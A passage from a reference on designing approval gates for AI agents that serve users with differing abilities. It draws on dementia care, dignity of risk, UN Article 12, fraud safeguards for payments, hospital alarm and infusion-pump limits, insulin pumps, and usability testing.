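Accounts of people with severe impairment contained almost no complaints like these. The protections may have suited them better, but Meng and colleagues offer several other explanations. They used the tools less often, so they met fewer restrictions. They also expected less from the tools, sometimes only to hear what to do next. Caregivers did much of the difficult work. "We basically click for him, and he just follows," one relative said.

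Some people may also have lost the ability to notice or object to a restriction. A relative said of a woman with severe impairment, "She just does whatever she's told." Her compliance doesn't show whether she minded.

A 69-year-old man with moderate impairment gave better evidence that the limited answers suited the user. He said he would once have been quite angry about getting so little information, but he could feel himself slowing down, and the answers were now "just right for me". He could compare his needs before and after he slowed down, which a caregiver can't do on someone else's behalf.

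A company that judged its gate by complaints or caregiver satisfaction could therefore mistake obedience for approval. Meng and colleagues suggest also measuring whether users understand the AI's suggestions and how often they challenge or change them. They propose letting users mark decisions they feel competent to make, and relaxing oversight when someone repeatedly shows sound judgment on minor matters. However, inferring impairment from behavior also carries risks.

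### Dignity of risk and Article 12

Dignity of risk is the idea that respecting people includes letting them take ordinary risks. According to the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, Robert Perske brought the concept back from a trip to Scandinavia. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the language of its time, Perske argued that people with intellectual disabilities should have a "fair and prudent share of risk-taking". Perske wrote that shielding them from normal risks harms their dignity and development and makes other people think less of them.

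The argument about development is weaker for someone whose abilities are declining, but the argument about dignity still applies. Dignity does not justify every risk, since Perske's phrase includes the word "prudent". The argument is hardest to apply when a person wants to take a risk they don't understand.

*Not Wanting to Lose the Dignity of Risk* (De Medeiros, Berlinger and Girling, 2022) applies the idea to people who live alone with dementia, who make up an estimated third of the more than 47 million people with the condition. A gate that requires a caregiver's approval could leave someone living alone unable to act whenever nobody answers.

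Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities addresses the same conflict in law. It recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, which means they can hold rights and make decisions with legal effect. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1 (2014)* distinguishes legal capacity from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. The committee argues that weaker skills never justify taking away the right to decide, and that governments should provide support instead.

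In supported decision-making, a helper might explain the options or help the person communicate a choice, but the person makes the choice. Substitute decision-making gives the choice to somebody else, who often decides according to what they believe is in the person's best interests. If nobody can establish what the person wants after significant efforts, the committee calls for a decision based on the best interpretation of their will and preferences. It also wants people protected against manipulation in a way that respects "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

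An agent that explains in plain words that a payment is going to an unfamiliar account supports the user's decision. If the agent refuses to pay until the user's daughter agrees, whether it still supports the user's decision depends on how she got that power. If the user chose her and can remove her, her approval is a safeguard the user arranged. If the company required her approval because of a diagnosis, she is much closer to a substitute decision-maker, and the objection to paternalism in assistive robotics also applies.

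The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and": removing a person's legal capacity, allowing others to appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and basing decisions on the person's best interests. It later corrected "and" to "or", which suggests that any one feature is enough for an arrangement to count. But the convention the committee oversees binds governments rather than software companies, and many countries still have guardianship laws. Lawyers also disagree about how to handle manipulation and people whose wishes are unclear.

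### The case for a second approver

A second approver is easiest to justify where there is a risk of fraud. The Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) says that most digital payment fraud in India now works by deceiving account holders into sending money themselves. Another confirmation prompt would go to the same deceived person. A relative who isn't on the phone with the fraudster is more likely to notice the fraud.

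In April 2026, the Reserve Bank proposed that a trusted person approve transfers above ₹50,000, a little over $500. Such transfers accounted for nearly 92% of the money lost in reported frauds. The check would have applied by default to everyone aged 70 or over and to people with disabilities, who could opt out after a 24-hour wait. Unless they opted out, a deaf engineer would have needed someone else's approval, despite being no easier to deceive than a hearing colleague. The Reserve Bank itself asked whether the rule should cover all disabled people.

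The November draft drops the automatic link to age and disability. Any customer could choose the check, and a transfer would lapse if the trusted person didn't approve it within an hour (Deccan Chronicle, *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers*, 2026). Customers would set the limit themselves (Panda, *RBI Wants Customers To Control Digital Payments*, 2026). The proposal is now what this reference calls a user-level policy. There is no evidence yet of its effect, since the proposed starting date is July 1, 2027 (MK, *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud*). The check would not cover payments to merchants or those made through UPI, India's instant payment system.

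Better evidence comes from a 2016 model law in the United States, which 30 states had adopted in some version by 2020. It lets financial professionals delay a payment from an older client's account when they suspect exploitation. They can also call a trusted contact. Carlin, Umar and Yi (2022), in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, used the different adoption dates to estimate the law's effect. After adoption, financial professionals filed fewer reports of elder abuse with the Treasury, and the FBI recorded fewer financial crimes against older people. Isolated people benefited most. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* puts the fall in reports at 15% of the average level.

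Reports could have fallen because professionals stopped reporting cases they had already resolved, but the separate fall in recorded crimes makes a real reduction more likely. States often adopted holds and trusted contacts together, so the result doesn't show how well either would work alone. The researchers also found no increase in complaints against advisers, which is some evidence against gross misuse, but a client with dementia may not complain about an unnecessary hold.

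Unlike caregiver approval, the US scheme also relies on a professional outside the household, who steps in only when something looks suspicious, so most payments go through untouched. That independence matters because caregivers and relatives often commit the abuse themselves. An agent that sent every payment to a dishonest son for approval would give him more control over the account.

### A payment to a new recipient

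Suppose a 74-year-old man with mild memory impairment asks an agent to pay a $600 deposit to a roofer he has never paid. A caller has just told him that the roof is about to leak. Assume that one in 20 such payments is a fraud or a mistake and that he can't get the money back. Without an approval gate, the expected loss is $30.

The invented figures below compare four arrangements. For the man with mild impairment, an immediate prompt is assumed to catch 20% of wrong payments, a one-day delay 40%, and a caregiver 70%. A person with severe impairment is assumed to catch none without help. "Other costs" include time, waiting and, for caregiver approval, $5 for genuine payments that the caregiver wrongly refuses.

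| Arrangement | Other costs | Total expected cost, mild impairment | Total expected cost, severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| User approves | $1 | $25 | $31 |
| One-day delay, user can cancel | $3 | $21 | $33 |
| Caregiver approves | $8 | $17 | $17 |

The delay helps the man with mild impairment more than an immediate prompt would because the caller's pressure has time to fade. But he may have forgotten the payment by the next day, so the reminder should include the roofer's name, what the money is for and when he asked for the payment. For the person with severe impairment, both the prompt and the delay add effort without catching anything.

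The totals leave out how much the user values deciding without a relative's permission. If the man with mild impairment values that at more than $4 per payment, the delay is better for him than caregiver approval. The person with severe impairment would have to value it at more than $13 for having no gate to be better. But that value may be impossible to learn if the person can no longer express it, and a caregiver's estimate may reflect the caregiver's own wish for control.

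Caregiver approval also depends on the caregiver being honest, because a caregiver who is stealing would approve the theft. If such theft accounted for more than about a fifth of the wrong payments, the delay would be better than caregiver approval for the man with mild impairment, even if he didn't mind asking permission.

The default when nobody answers also matters. The Reserve Bank's April paper included a one-hour delay for transfers of ₹10,000 or more, after which the money would go through unless the customer cancelled. The November draft drops that delay, and its trusted-person check instead cancels the transfer if nobody answers. That may be fine for the roofer's deposit, but it could be harmful if the man needed the payment to keep his electricity on and his daughter was on a plane and couldn't answer.

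During the delay, the agent could also notify the daughter without giving her a veto. Similarly, a bank in Ireland can call a trusted contact who has no power to decide. If her phone call raised the chance of catching a wrong payment from 40% to 60%, it would save another $6 on average. The man would still decide, though he would lose some privacy.

### Deciding in advance

The UN committee treats advance planning as a form of support. People can record their wishes and decide when they take effect, without waiting for someone to judge that they lack capacity. An agent could let a man with mild impairment choose a friend to approve payments above $500 to new recipients, starting now or on a date he picks. He might later want to cancel the arrangement, or a fraudster might persuade him to. The 24-hour wait in the Reserve Bank's April proposal would give the friend or the bank time to speak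 to him before the arrangement ended. A much longer wait would make it harder to claim that he was still in control.

Caregivers can also supply facts without approving each action. *AI-Care* (2026) describes a prototype agent for Alzheimer's care in which caregivers maintain a record of allergies and medications that the patient and the agent can read but not change. The software checks requests against this record and can block a to-do item that conflicts with a known allergy. A similar check in grocery shopping could stop the replacement granola without asking a daughter to review every basket. The prototype is not a fully validated clinical system, and its safeguards depend on accurate records. If the daughter entered the wrong allergy, the patient would have to persuade her to correct it.

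## Hospital alarms and infusion pumps: fitting limits to the patient

Hospitals are the best-measured example of applying one set of limits to people who differ. Their monitors sound an alarm when a vital sign leaves a set range, and their infusion pumps warn a nurse who enters an unusual dose. The analogy with agents is only partial because, in this reference's model, the nurse bears the burden of answering, c, while the patient bears the loss, L. A nurse also looks after several patients, so needless alarms for one can slow the response to another.

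### When a patient's normal value lies outside the limits

A bedside monitor compares each reading, such as heart rate or blood oxygen, with an upper and a lower limit. The alarm sounds when a reading is outside those limits, sometimes only after it has stayed there for a set time. The manufacturer supplies default limits, the hospital can change them for a whole ward, and staff can adjust them for one patient. As with an approval gate, somebody has to decide where to set the threshold, but an alarm doesn't block any action.

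If the lower limit for heart rate is 50 beats per minute and a patient's resting heart rate is normally 47, the alarm will keep sounding while nothing is wrong. *Customizing Alarm Limits Based on Specific Needs of Patients* (Cvach, Kitchens et al., 2017) describes a patient like this, who set off 119 low-heart-rate alarms in 12 hours. The ward averaged 20 alarms of all kinds per bed per day. The same thing happens to people with lung disease whose oxygen level is usually below 90%, and to people whose blood pressure is always high.

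A few patients produce most of the alarms. On one heart ward, Cvach and colleagues counted 5,711 alarms in a day from 45 patients, an average of 127 each. Four patients accounted for 78% of them, and nine had no alarms at all. Some of the four may not have had unusual baselines, since a loose sensor or a worsening illness can also set off hundreds of alarms.

Changing the limit for everyone reduces the total number of alarms, but a small share of patients still accounts for most of them. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* compared different settings for oxygen alarms. Lowering the limit from 90% to 88% and lengthening the delay from 15 to 25 seconds cut alarms by 62%. At every setting, 10% of patients accounted for more than half of the alarms.

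A default can also be too tight and too loose for the same person. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* (Fidler, Pelter and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient who arrives with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and a resting heart rate of 130 to 140. With default limits of 50 and 130, the upper alarm sounds repeatedly, but the lower limit is too low to alert staff when treatment brings the rate down to normal. Limits of 100 and 150 would cause fewer alarms and would alert staff to that change. Widening the defaults for every patient would quiet the upper alarm but make the lower one even less useful. The switch user who wants a prompt about granola but not about dish soap has much the same problem.

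### What happened when hospitals changed the limits

Staff who hear too many alarms may respond slowly or stop responding. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue, and its counterpart among agent users is approval fatigue. Several hospitals have tried to reduce alarm fatigue, and some have greatly reduced the number of alarms.

Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor alarm fatigue*, report that critical alarms fell 43% on one ward after it changed its defaults, trained nurses to set limits for each patient and adopted a monitoring policy. Dandoy, Davies and Flesch (2014), in *A team-based approach to reducing cardiac monitor alarms*, describe a program whose staff followed standard steps for ordering and reassessing each patient's limits, and stopped monitoring patients who no longer needed it. As compliance rose from 38% to 95%, alarms fell from 180 to 40 per patient per day.

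Boston Medical Center had the largest fall in alarms. Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue* reports that weekly alarms on a 24-bed heart unit fell from 88,000 to 10,000, or from about 520 per bed per day to 60. The hospital removed many low-level alarms that didn't need an immediate response. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) reports that it also raised some warnings to crisis alarms, which demand immediate action, and had nurses tailor the settings to individual patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* lists heart-rate limits among the alarms that researchers led by Deborah Whalen moved to the crisis level. The remaining alarms were more likely to need a nurse's attention.

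All three hospitals changed several things at once, so their results don't show how much the individual limits contributed. Evidence on individual limits in routine use is less encouraging. Fidler and colleagues studied 337 intensive care patients who had heart-rate alarms. Staff changed the limits for only 51% of them, and the first change came after a median of 17.9 hours. Many of the other patients probably didn't need a change, since that group had a median of 4 alarms during their stay, compared with 64 for those whose limits staff changed.

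Most changes that staff did make were too small. The median adjustment was five beats per minute for the upper limit and one for the lower, and the alarm rate did not fall. In one case, someone lowered a patient's limit from 50 to 48 after two alarms in five minutes. The patient's heart rate kept dipping just below 48, and the alarm sounded 41 more times in the next 2.6 hours. An adjustable setting does little good if people adjust it late or by too little.

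Prompting staff to reconsider the limit seems to help somewhat. In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tried software that displayed a message on the monitor if staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or if the reading had been outside its limit for more than 20% of that time. The nurse could then change the limit immediately. Medium-priority alarms fell by 9% for heart rate, 12% for breathing rate and 16% for arterial blood pressure, but oxygen alarms did not change. The unit had already loosened its oxygen limit two years earlier, which may have left less to gain. Some of the researchers worked for Philips, which makes the software.

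The most recent review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026), draws cautious conclusions from nine studies. In one, moving the limits for heart and breathing rate by about 15% reduced alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, total alarms rose after staff began setting individual limits. The review also cites an earlier meta-analysis in which alarm programs had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) concluded from a pilot in one intensive care unit that changing the defaults and teaching staff about them is not a sure remedy either.

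### Did patients come to harm?

A fall in alarms doesn't show that patients are as safe as before, because a hospital could eliminate alarms completely by unplugging its monitors. A rise isn't always bad either. For the patient with atrial fibrillation, for example, a lower limit of 100 adds an alarm that the staff would want.

Ferreira and colleagues found that studies rarely measured what happened to patients. Ruppel and colleagues did review deaths and resuscitations, and found none linked to alarms before or after the software was introduced. But the second period included only 659 patients. Zero events in a group that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 220, so the study could have missed a small increase in serious harm. Fewer nurses said afterwards that they had seen someone ignore an important alarm, which is encouraging but relies on their memory.

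Wong, who directs a patient-safety organization, says that wider alarm limits for heart rate and oxygen at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center coincided with fewer rescue events and fewer transfers to intensive care. Those are the right outcomes to measure, although other changes in care could also have reduced them.

A safety measure can also be specific to the alarm. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) set out to cut the oxygen alarms that stopped by themselves from 14 to seven per patient per hour. They also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed between 90% and 95%, because fewer alarms would be no improvement if the babies spent less time in that range. A company that cuts an agent's prompts could count refunds, cancelled bookings and corrected messages separately for users with different needs.

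### Soft and hard limits in infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers medication into a vein at a set rate. Most hospital pumps now contain a drug library, a list of medications with standard concentrations and dose limits that the hospital has chosen. When a nurse programs an infusion, the pump checks the dose against the library before starting.

A soft limit triggers a warning that the nurse can override by confirming the dose. With a hard limit, the nurse has to change the dose, cancel the infusion or program it without the drug library. These limits are much closer to an approval gate than a heart-rate alarm is, because the pump doesn't act until the nurse responds. A soft limit resembles an approval prompt, and a hard limit resembles a rule that blocks an agent's action outright.

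Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analyzed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. On average, staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced 68% of what they call "good catches", meaning alerts after which staff changed the infusion. But they counted every hard-limit alert as a catch, whether or not the dose first entered was a mistake, so the 68% is weak evidence of how accurate hard limits are. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

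Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019), in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, found that nurses in newborn intensive care overrode 79% of warnings about doses above the soft maximum. They cancelled or changed the dose in the other 2,093 cases. The pumps also blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum, some at many times the permitted dose.

Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of those 160 hard stops. Fifteen were true discrepancies, but in the other five, nurses seem to have entered a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing in 15 to 30 minutes instead of an hour. They used rates two to four times the dose, so this practice can't explain an attempt at 29 times the maximum. Hard limits work well at that extreme because no baby could need the dose, but they are harder to justify when a dose is wrong for most patients and right for a few.

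Those few patients can produce a large share of the alerts. In one month, a single baby accounted for 75% of them, nearly all about a sedative and an opioid. A patient who has built up tolerance to such drugs may need doses above the usual range, and a nurse would then have to override the same warning repeatedly.

Strict limits can also lead staff to bypass the library. Nurses can run a pump in basic mode, which skips the dose limits, and they did so for about 13% of infusions in the newborn unit and 4% in the study of 90 institutions. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites a hospital where some departments bypassed the library 34% of the time, partly because staff found certain limits too strict. Bypassing the library removes the needless warnings, but it also removes the protection against tenfold errors. Agent users make a similar trade when they turn off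 all permission checks.

### How to read an override rate

A 93% override rate could come from careless staff, or from careful staff working with a limit set in the wrong place. The example below uses invented numbers for two hospitals with 1,000 soft-limit alerts each, on the assumption that staff never change a correct dose.

| | Limit too strict, careful staff | Better limit, careless staff |
|---|---|---|
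| Alerts where the dose was wrong for the patient | 75 | 300 |
| Wrong doses that staff corrected | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong doses that staff let through | 5 | 230 |
| Correct doses that staff let through | 925 | 700 |
| Override rate | 93% | 93% |

In the model's terms, q is 0.93 in the first hospital and 0.23 in the second. The first should loosen its limit. If the second did the same, it would catch even fewer mistakes, so it needs clearer warnings or less hurried staff. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen overrides would distinguish the hospitals, because about 25 would be mistakes in the second and probably one or none in the first. The high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is ambiguous in the same way.

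Reviews of overrides have found many to be justified. *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides* examined maximum-dose warnings in intensive care, most often for insulin, and judged almost 90% of the overrides clinically appropriate. These warnings came from decision-support software, not pumps, so the figure may not apply to the overrides counted by Souza and colleagues, who had no information on which drugs were involved or whether the overrides were right.

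Even a perfect review of overrides would miss a dose that is too high for the patient but within the library's limits, because the pump gives no warning and there is no override to review. This can happen with an ordinary dose of a drug that builds up when a patient's kidneys are failing. A hospital may therefore have a low override rate even if its pumps fail to stop many unsafe doses for atypical patients. To find these cases, the hospital has to start with the harm and trace it back to the dose.

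Hospitals can also test limits before using them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a test in which researchers turned a newborn unit's past error reports into test cases, including infusion rates two, five and ten times too high. They programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 kg and 3.5 kg, with and without the errors. An agent's developers could do the same with imaginary shoppers, one with a severe allergy and another with very little money, and check which purchases the gate lets through for each.

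### Somebody has to look after an individual limit

An individual limit goes out of date when the patient's condition changes. If staff raise the upper heart-rate limit to 150 for the patient with atrial fibrillation and treatment brings the rate down to 80, a later jump to 140 won't trigger an alarm. The software that Ruppel and colleagues tested wouldn't flag the outdated limit, because it responds to limits that cause too many alarms, and this one causes too few.

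Intensive care units often don't fit alarm limits to the patient. According to *Staff perspectives on the influence of patient characteristics on alarm management*, staff commonly keep the manufacturer's limits or the previous shift's, and adapt them mainly when a patient's condition changes or a complication occurs. In the hospital that Fidler and colleagues studied, policy called for a review at each nursing handover, and most changes did cluster around 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The monitors also returned to the default limits whenever a new patient took the bed.

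In its *Guideline for Patient Monitoring and Medical Alarm Systems in hospitals* (2025), the Dutch Society for Medical Physics (NVKF) recommends alarm limits that suit the individual patient, and staff who have both the training and the authority to change them. It also tells hospitals to write down who is responsible for each task.

An agent's user has no nurse or handover and usually has to do this job alone. Someone who turns off most prompts after hand surgery, because answering them hurts, may forget the change once the hand has healed. The agent could ask for an end date when the user changes the setting, and check with them on that date.

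## Insulin pumps: built-in limits, blind users and pregnancy

People who wear an insulin pump at home usually answer its warnings themselves and bear the results, whereas in a hospital a nurse answers the warnings and the patient bears the results. Home pumps are therefore more like AI agents than hospital equipment is, although evidence from pumps still applies to agents only by analogy.

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, nerves and kidneys over the years, while too much can leave someone confused or unconscious within hours. A dose can't be removed from the body, so the remedy is to eat sugar, which works only if the person notices in time.

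### When the pump acts and when it asks

An automated insulin system has a sensor under the skin that measures glucose, a pump that delivers insulin, and an algorithm that calculates how much to deliver to keep glucose near a target. Dexcom's *Connect with the Tandem Mobi system* describes Control-IQ+, the algorithm in pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. The algorithm predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts delivery every five minutes. If it predicts that glucose will exceed 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), it can give an extra dose. Instead of requiring the user's approval for this dose, the system limits it to 60% of the calculated correction, at most once an hour.

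Meals work differently. The user enters the carbohydrates they plan to eat, and the pump proposes a dose, calculated roughly like this:

dose = carbohydrates ÷ grams covered by one unit + (glucose − target) ÷ drop per unit − insulin still active

Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrates and one unit of insulin covers 10 grams. The user's glucose is 180, the target is 110, each unit lowers glucose by 35, and one unit is still active from earlier. The pump calculates a dose of 7 units (6 for the meal, plus 2 to lower glucose to the target, minus the 1 still active), which the user checks and confirms. The pump also will not deliver any single dose above a set maximum, like a hard limit on a hospital pump.

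### Confirming a dose by counting beeps

Diabetes is a leading cause of blindness, so pump makers can expect some customers who can't read a screen. Elsea (2016), in *Accessibility of Insulin Pumps in 2015*, describes how a totally blind user managed with her old pump, which beeped at every button press. To correct a glucose reading of 180 when the pump's target was 100, she pressed the up arrow and counted 80 beeps. She couldn't read the dose the pump recommended, but if another press produced no beep, she knew it recommended no more insulin.

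Elsea tried seven newer pumps at a diabetes event and found that most had dropped these beeps. On one, "yes" and "no" switched between the left and right buttons. On Tandem's touchscreen pump, the icons moved from page to page, and she couldn't do anything without help.

Trolio, Hamilton and Sukhai, in *The Impact of the Current Accessibility of Insulin Pumps*, surveyed 177 people in Canada, mostly people with diabetes and sight loss, and some relatives and clinicians who answered for them. About one in five said that manufacturers, nurses, doctors or others had advised against using a pump. Of the fears respondents described, 64% concerned a wrong dose. They recruited respondents through organizations for blind people. The survey didn't count dosing errors, so it doesn't show how often people came to harm.

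One respondent had trouble confirming doses because 8, 6 and 0 looked almost identical even when magnified. If each unit lowers that person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, taking eight units instead of six could leave it at 50 rather than 130, which is dangerously low. A second confirmation screen with the same small digits would increase c, the burden of answering, but barely increase q, the chance of catching the error.

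### What phone control changed

Tandem moved the confirmation to a phone, which can read it aloud. Maddix, writing for the American Council of the Blind, explains that blind users of the touchscreen pump could previously give themselves a mealtime dose only by counting beeps. That method did not account for their current glucose, so they had to work out the adjustment themselves. With the phone app, they hear each part of the calculation and can change the proposed dose. They confirm the dose several times, then unlock delivery with a fingerprint, face scan or passcode.

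The itemized calculation probably improves q more than the repeated confirmations do. A user who hears "60 grams" after entering 50 can find the mistake, whereas the total alone might sound plausible. An agent's prompt could itemize a payment in the same way.

Maddix still needed sighted help to install the upgrade, and says that blind users generally can't refill the pump alone, which is needed every two or three days. Tandem's newer pump, the Mobi, has an iPhone app that lets blind people deliver doses, check the remaining insulin and hear instructions for changing the cartridge. The National Federation of the Blind (2025) commended Tandem for the app in July 2025. By then Maddix had a Mobi, according to the podcast episode *Accessible Devices Change Diabetes Care* (Eyes on Success, 2025). This is good evidence that blind people can operate the pump, but neither source compares their dosing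 errors with those of sighted users.

The official wording is more cautious. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Tandem Mobi System with Control-IQ+ Technology* requires users to have "adequate vision and/or hearing" to recognize all the pump's functions, including its alarms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) repeats this condition in its review of the pump. Taken literally, the condition allows a blind person who hears well to use the pump but excludes a deafblind person who reads the app in braille and feels the pump vibrate.

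Hughes, Heydarian and colleagues (2026), in *The Society of Behavioral Medicine Supports Accessibility of Websites*, write that no US legislation requires medical devices to be accessible. They support a bill in Congress that would require accessibility for devices with digital screens, including insulin pumps.

### Pregnancy and a target that is too high

A blind user may need only a different way to confirm a dose, but a pregnant user can need a different glucose target. Studies of automated pumps usually measure the time glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. *Use of Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System during Pregnancy* says pregnant women are advised to stay between 63 and 140 mg/dL more than 70% of the time. Higher glucose endangers the baby, and insulin needs typically double or triple in later pregnancy. A target chosen to protect most adults from low glucose may therefore be too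 high for a pregnant woman.

Two randomized trials compared automated systems with women's usual insulin treatment. In the table, HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | AiDAPT (2023) | CRISTAL (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Nine UK clinics | 12 hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands |
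| Women randomized | 124 | 95 |
| Automated system | CamAPS FX | MiniMed 780G |
| Glucose target | 81–90 mg/dL recommended | 100 mg/dL or higher |
| HbA1c needed to enter | 6.5% to 10% | 10% or lower |
| Time in pregnancy range, automated | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Time in pregnancy range, usual treatment | 55.6% | 63.2% |
| Adjusted difference, percentage points | 10.5 (7.0 to 14.0) | 1.9 (−0.8 to 4.6) |

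AiDAPT found a clear benefit of about two and a half more hours in range each day. CRISTAL did not meet its main goal, although women using the 780G spent 6.6 percentage points more of the night in range and less time with low glucose.

The lower target does not explain the whole difference between the trials. Women using the two automated systems ended up within two percentage points of each other. About four-fifths of the gap between the trials' unadjusted results comes from the comparison groups, because women on usual treatment did much better in CRISTAL. The trial protocols, *AiDAPT* and *Closed-loop insulin delivery in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes (CRISTAL)*, help explain why. AiDAPT excluded women whose HbA1c was already below 6.5%, while CRISTAL admitted them, which left less room for improvement in CRISTAL.

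The systems differed in their algorithms, sensors and pumps as well as their targets. According to *HbA1c improvement in pregnant women with type 1 diabetes*, CamAPS FX is the only algorithm whose developers used data from pregnant women. *Listening to Women*, an interview study with AiDAPT participants, describes buttons that let them raise or lower background insulin by about a third for up to 12 hours. To isolate the effect of the target, a trial would have to give all the women the same system and randomly assign the lowest target each could choose.

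*Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* (Chillakanti, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports that some pregnant women whose pump's glucose target was too high for them entered carbohydrates they hadn't eaten, so that the pump would deliver more insulin. This may have made up for part of the high target, but it also left false meals in the pump's records. A limit on an AI agent could lead users to similar workarounds. Someone who can't raise a $500 payment threshold might split a $600 deposit into two payments to avoid the approval gate, which would then also miss a wrong account number.

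*Advanced Hybrid Closed Loop Systems in Pregnancy* (Stathi, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinics use every commercial algorithm during pregnancy, although only CamAPS and the 780G have a European license for it. A lower glucose target has to end on time, because insulin needs fall sharply after the birth.

### Users who build their own system

Some people with diabetes wanted settings that manufacturers didn't yet offer, so they wrote their own algorithms and published the code. Others could then install it on a phone, connect a pump, and choose their targets and limits.

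The CREATE trial, published in 2022, compared one of these open-source systems with a pump and sensor that did not automate dosing. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes it as a 24-week trial at four sites in New Zealand. Of the 97 children and adults, 44 used the open-source system. The share of time their glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while the comparison group's fell from 58% to 55%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 percentage points.

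Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. But 44 people over 24 weeks add up to only 20 years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as one severe episode per person every seven years. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, another open-source system. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The study had no comparison group, its participants already had fairly good control, and some of its authors worked for Tidepool, a nonprofit that was turning Loop into a regulated product.

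In *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, Wilkinson and de Bock (2023) argue that such studies should make clinicians less hesitant. The main safety objection is that a trial tests one version with trained users and close support, while at home someone can change the system's code, pair it with an old pump or enter a setting wrongly. No manufacturer has checked the resulting combination or will recall it. In 2019, the FDA warned against unauthorized diabetes devices after a person using several of them together needed treatment for an insulin overdose.

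Tidepool Loop keeps much of the open-source design, but an organization is responsible for it. The FDA cleared it in January 2023 as a controller for compatible pumps and sensors. Advocate Health (2026) lists it as the algorithm in the twiist pump, one of six automated systems on the US market. People who want adjustable settings can now get them without assembling the software themselves.

Open-source software has also helped with access. Roger Moore, who has been totally blind for more than 35 years, runs Loop with the iPhone's screen reader, according to the diabetes podcast The Glucose Never Lies. He practiced first on a simulator, then with saline in the pump, and finally with insulin. People could test an agent's permissions in similar stages, starting with a simulated shop, then filling a real basket without paying, and finally letting the agent use a card.

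### Testing with each group of users

FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) gives manufacturers nonbinding advice on assessing whether people can use a device safely. The agency revised it in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that its core expectations stayed the same.

Manufacturers should first describe who will use the device, including users' eyesight, hearing, dexterity and memory. They then identify the critical tasks, such as confirming an insulin dose, that could cause serious harm if done wrongly or not at all. In the final test, people from each distinct group perform every critical task with the finished design, under realistic conditions. Groups are distinct if their characteristics would probably affect how they use the device, or if they would do different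 tasks with it.

The FDA recommends testing with at least 15 people per group. If a disease causes impairments, the test should include people who have them, and the guidance mentions eye and nerve damage in users of diabetes devices. A manufacturer can decide not to design for such people, but the label should then explain what abilities users need, as Tandem's does for vision and hearing.

The number 15 comes from a 2003 study of 60 people using a software program. Random samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average, and every sample found at least 90%. The participants differed in computer experience, so the study doesn't show that 15 is enough for a group as varied as switch users.

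### The same test for an approval prompt

No rule requires developers of shopping agents to run such a test, but the method would carry over easily. People who perceive or answer prompts differently belong in different groups. An allergy doesn't change how someone uses a prompt, so the scenario given to every group can include one.

| Group | People | A problem the test might reveal |
|---|---|---|
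| Sighted, mouse or touchscreen | 15 | They approve without opening the details |
| Screen reader | 15 | They reach "Approve" before hearing the ingredients |
| Screen magnification | 15 | The price and the button never appear together |
| Switch scanning | 15 | The prompt expires while they are answering |
| Eye gaze | 15 | They approve by looking at the button |
| Mild memory impairment | 15 | They approve a payment they don't remember requesting |

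Each of the 90 participants would use their own equipment and settings. They might handle 30 prompts during ordinary errands, with play money and test accounts. Three of the prompts would contain serious errors: granola with an ingredient the imaginary shopper is allergic to, a deposit to the wrong account, and the cancellation of an accessible van. The test would include only a few errors because people catch more when they expect them. At 43 seconds per prompt, the slower switch user from earlier would need about 22 minutes to check and answer all 30.

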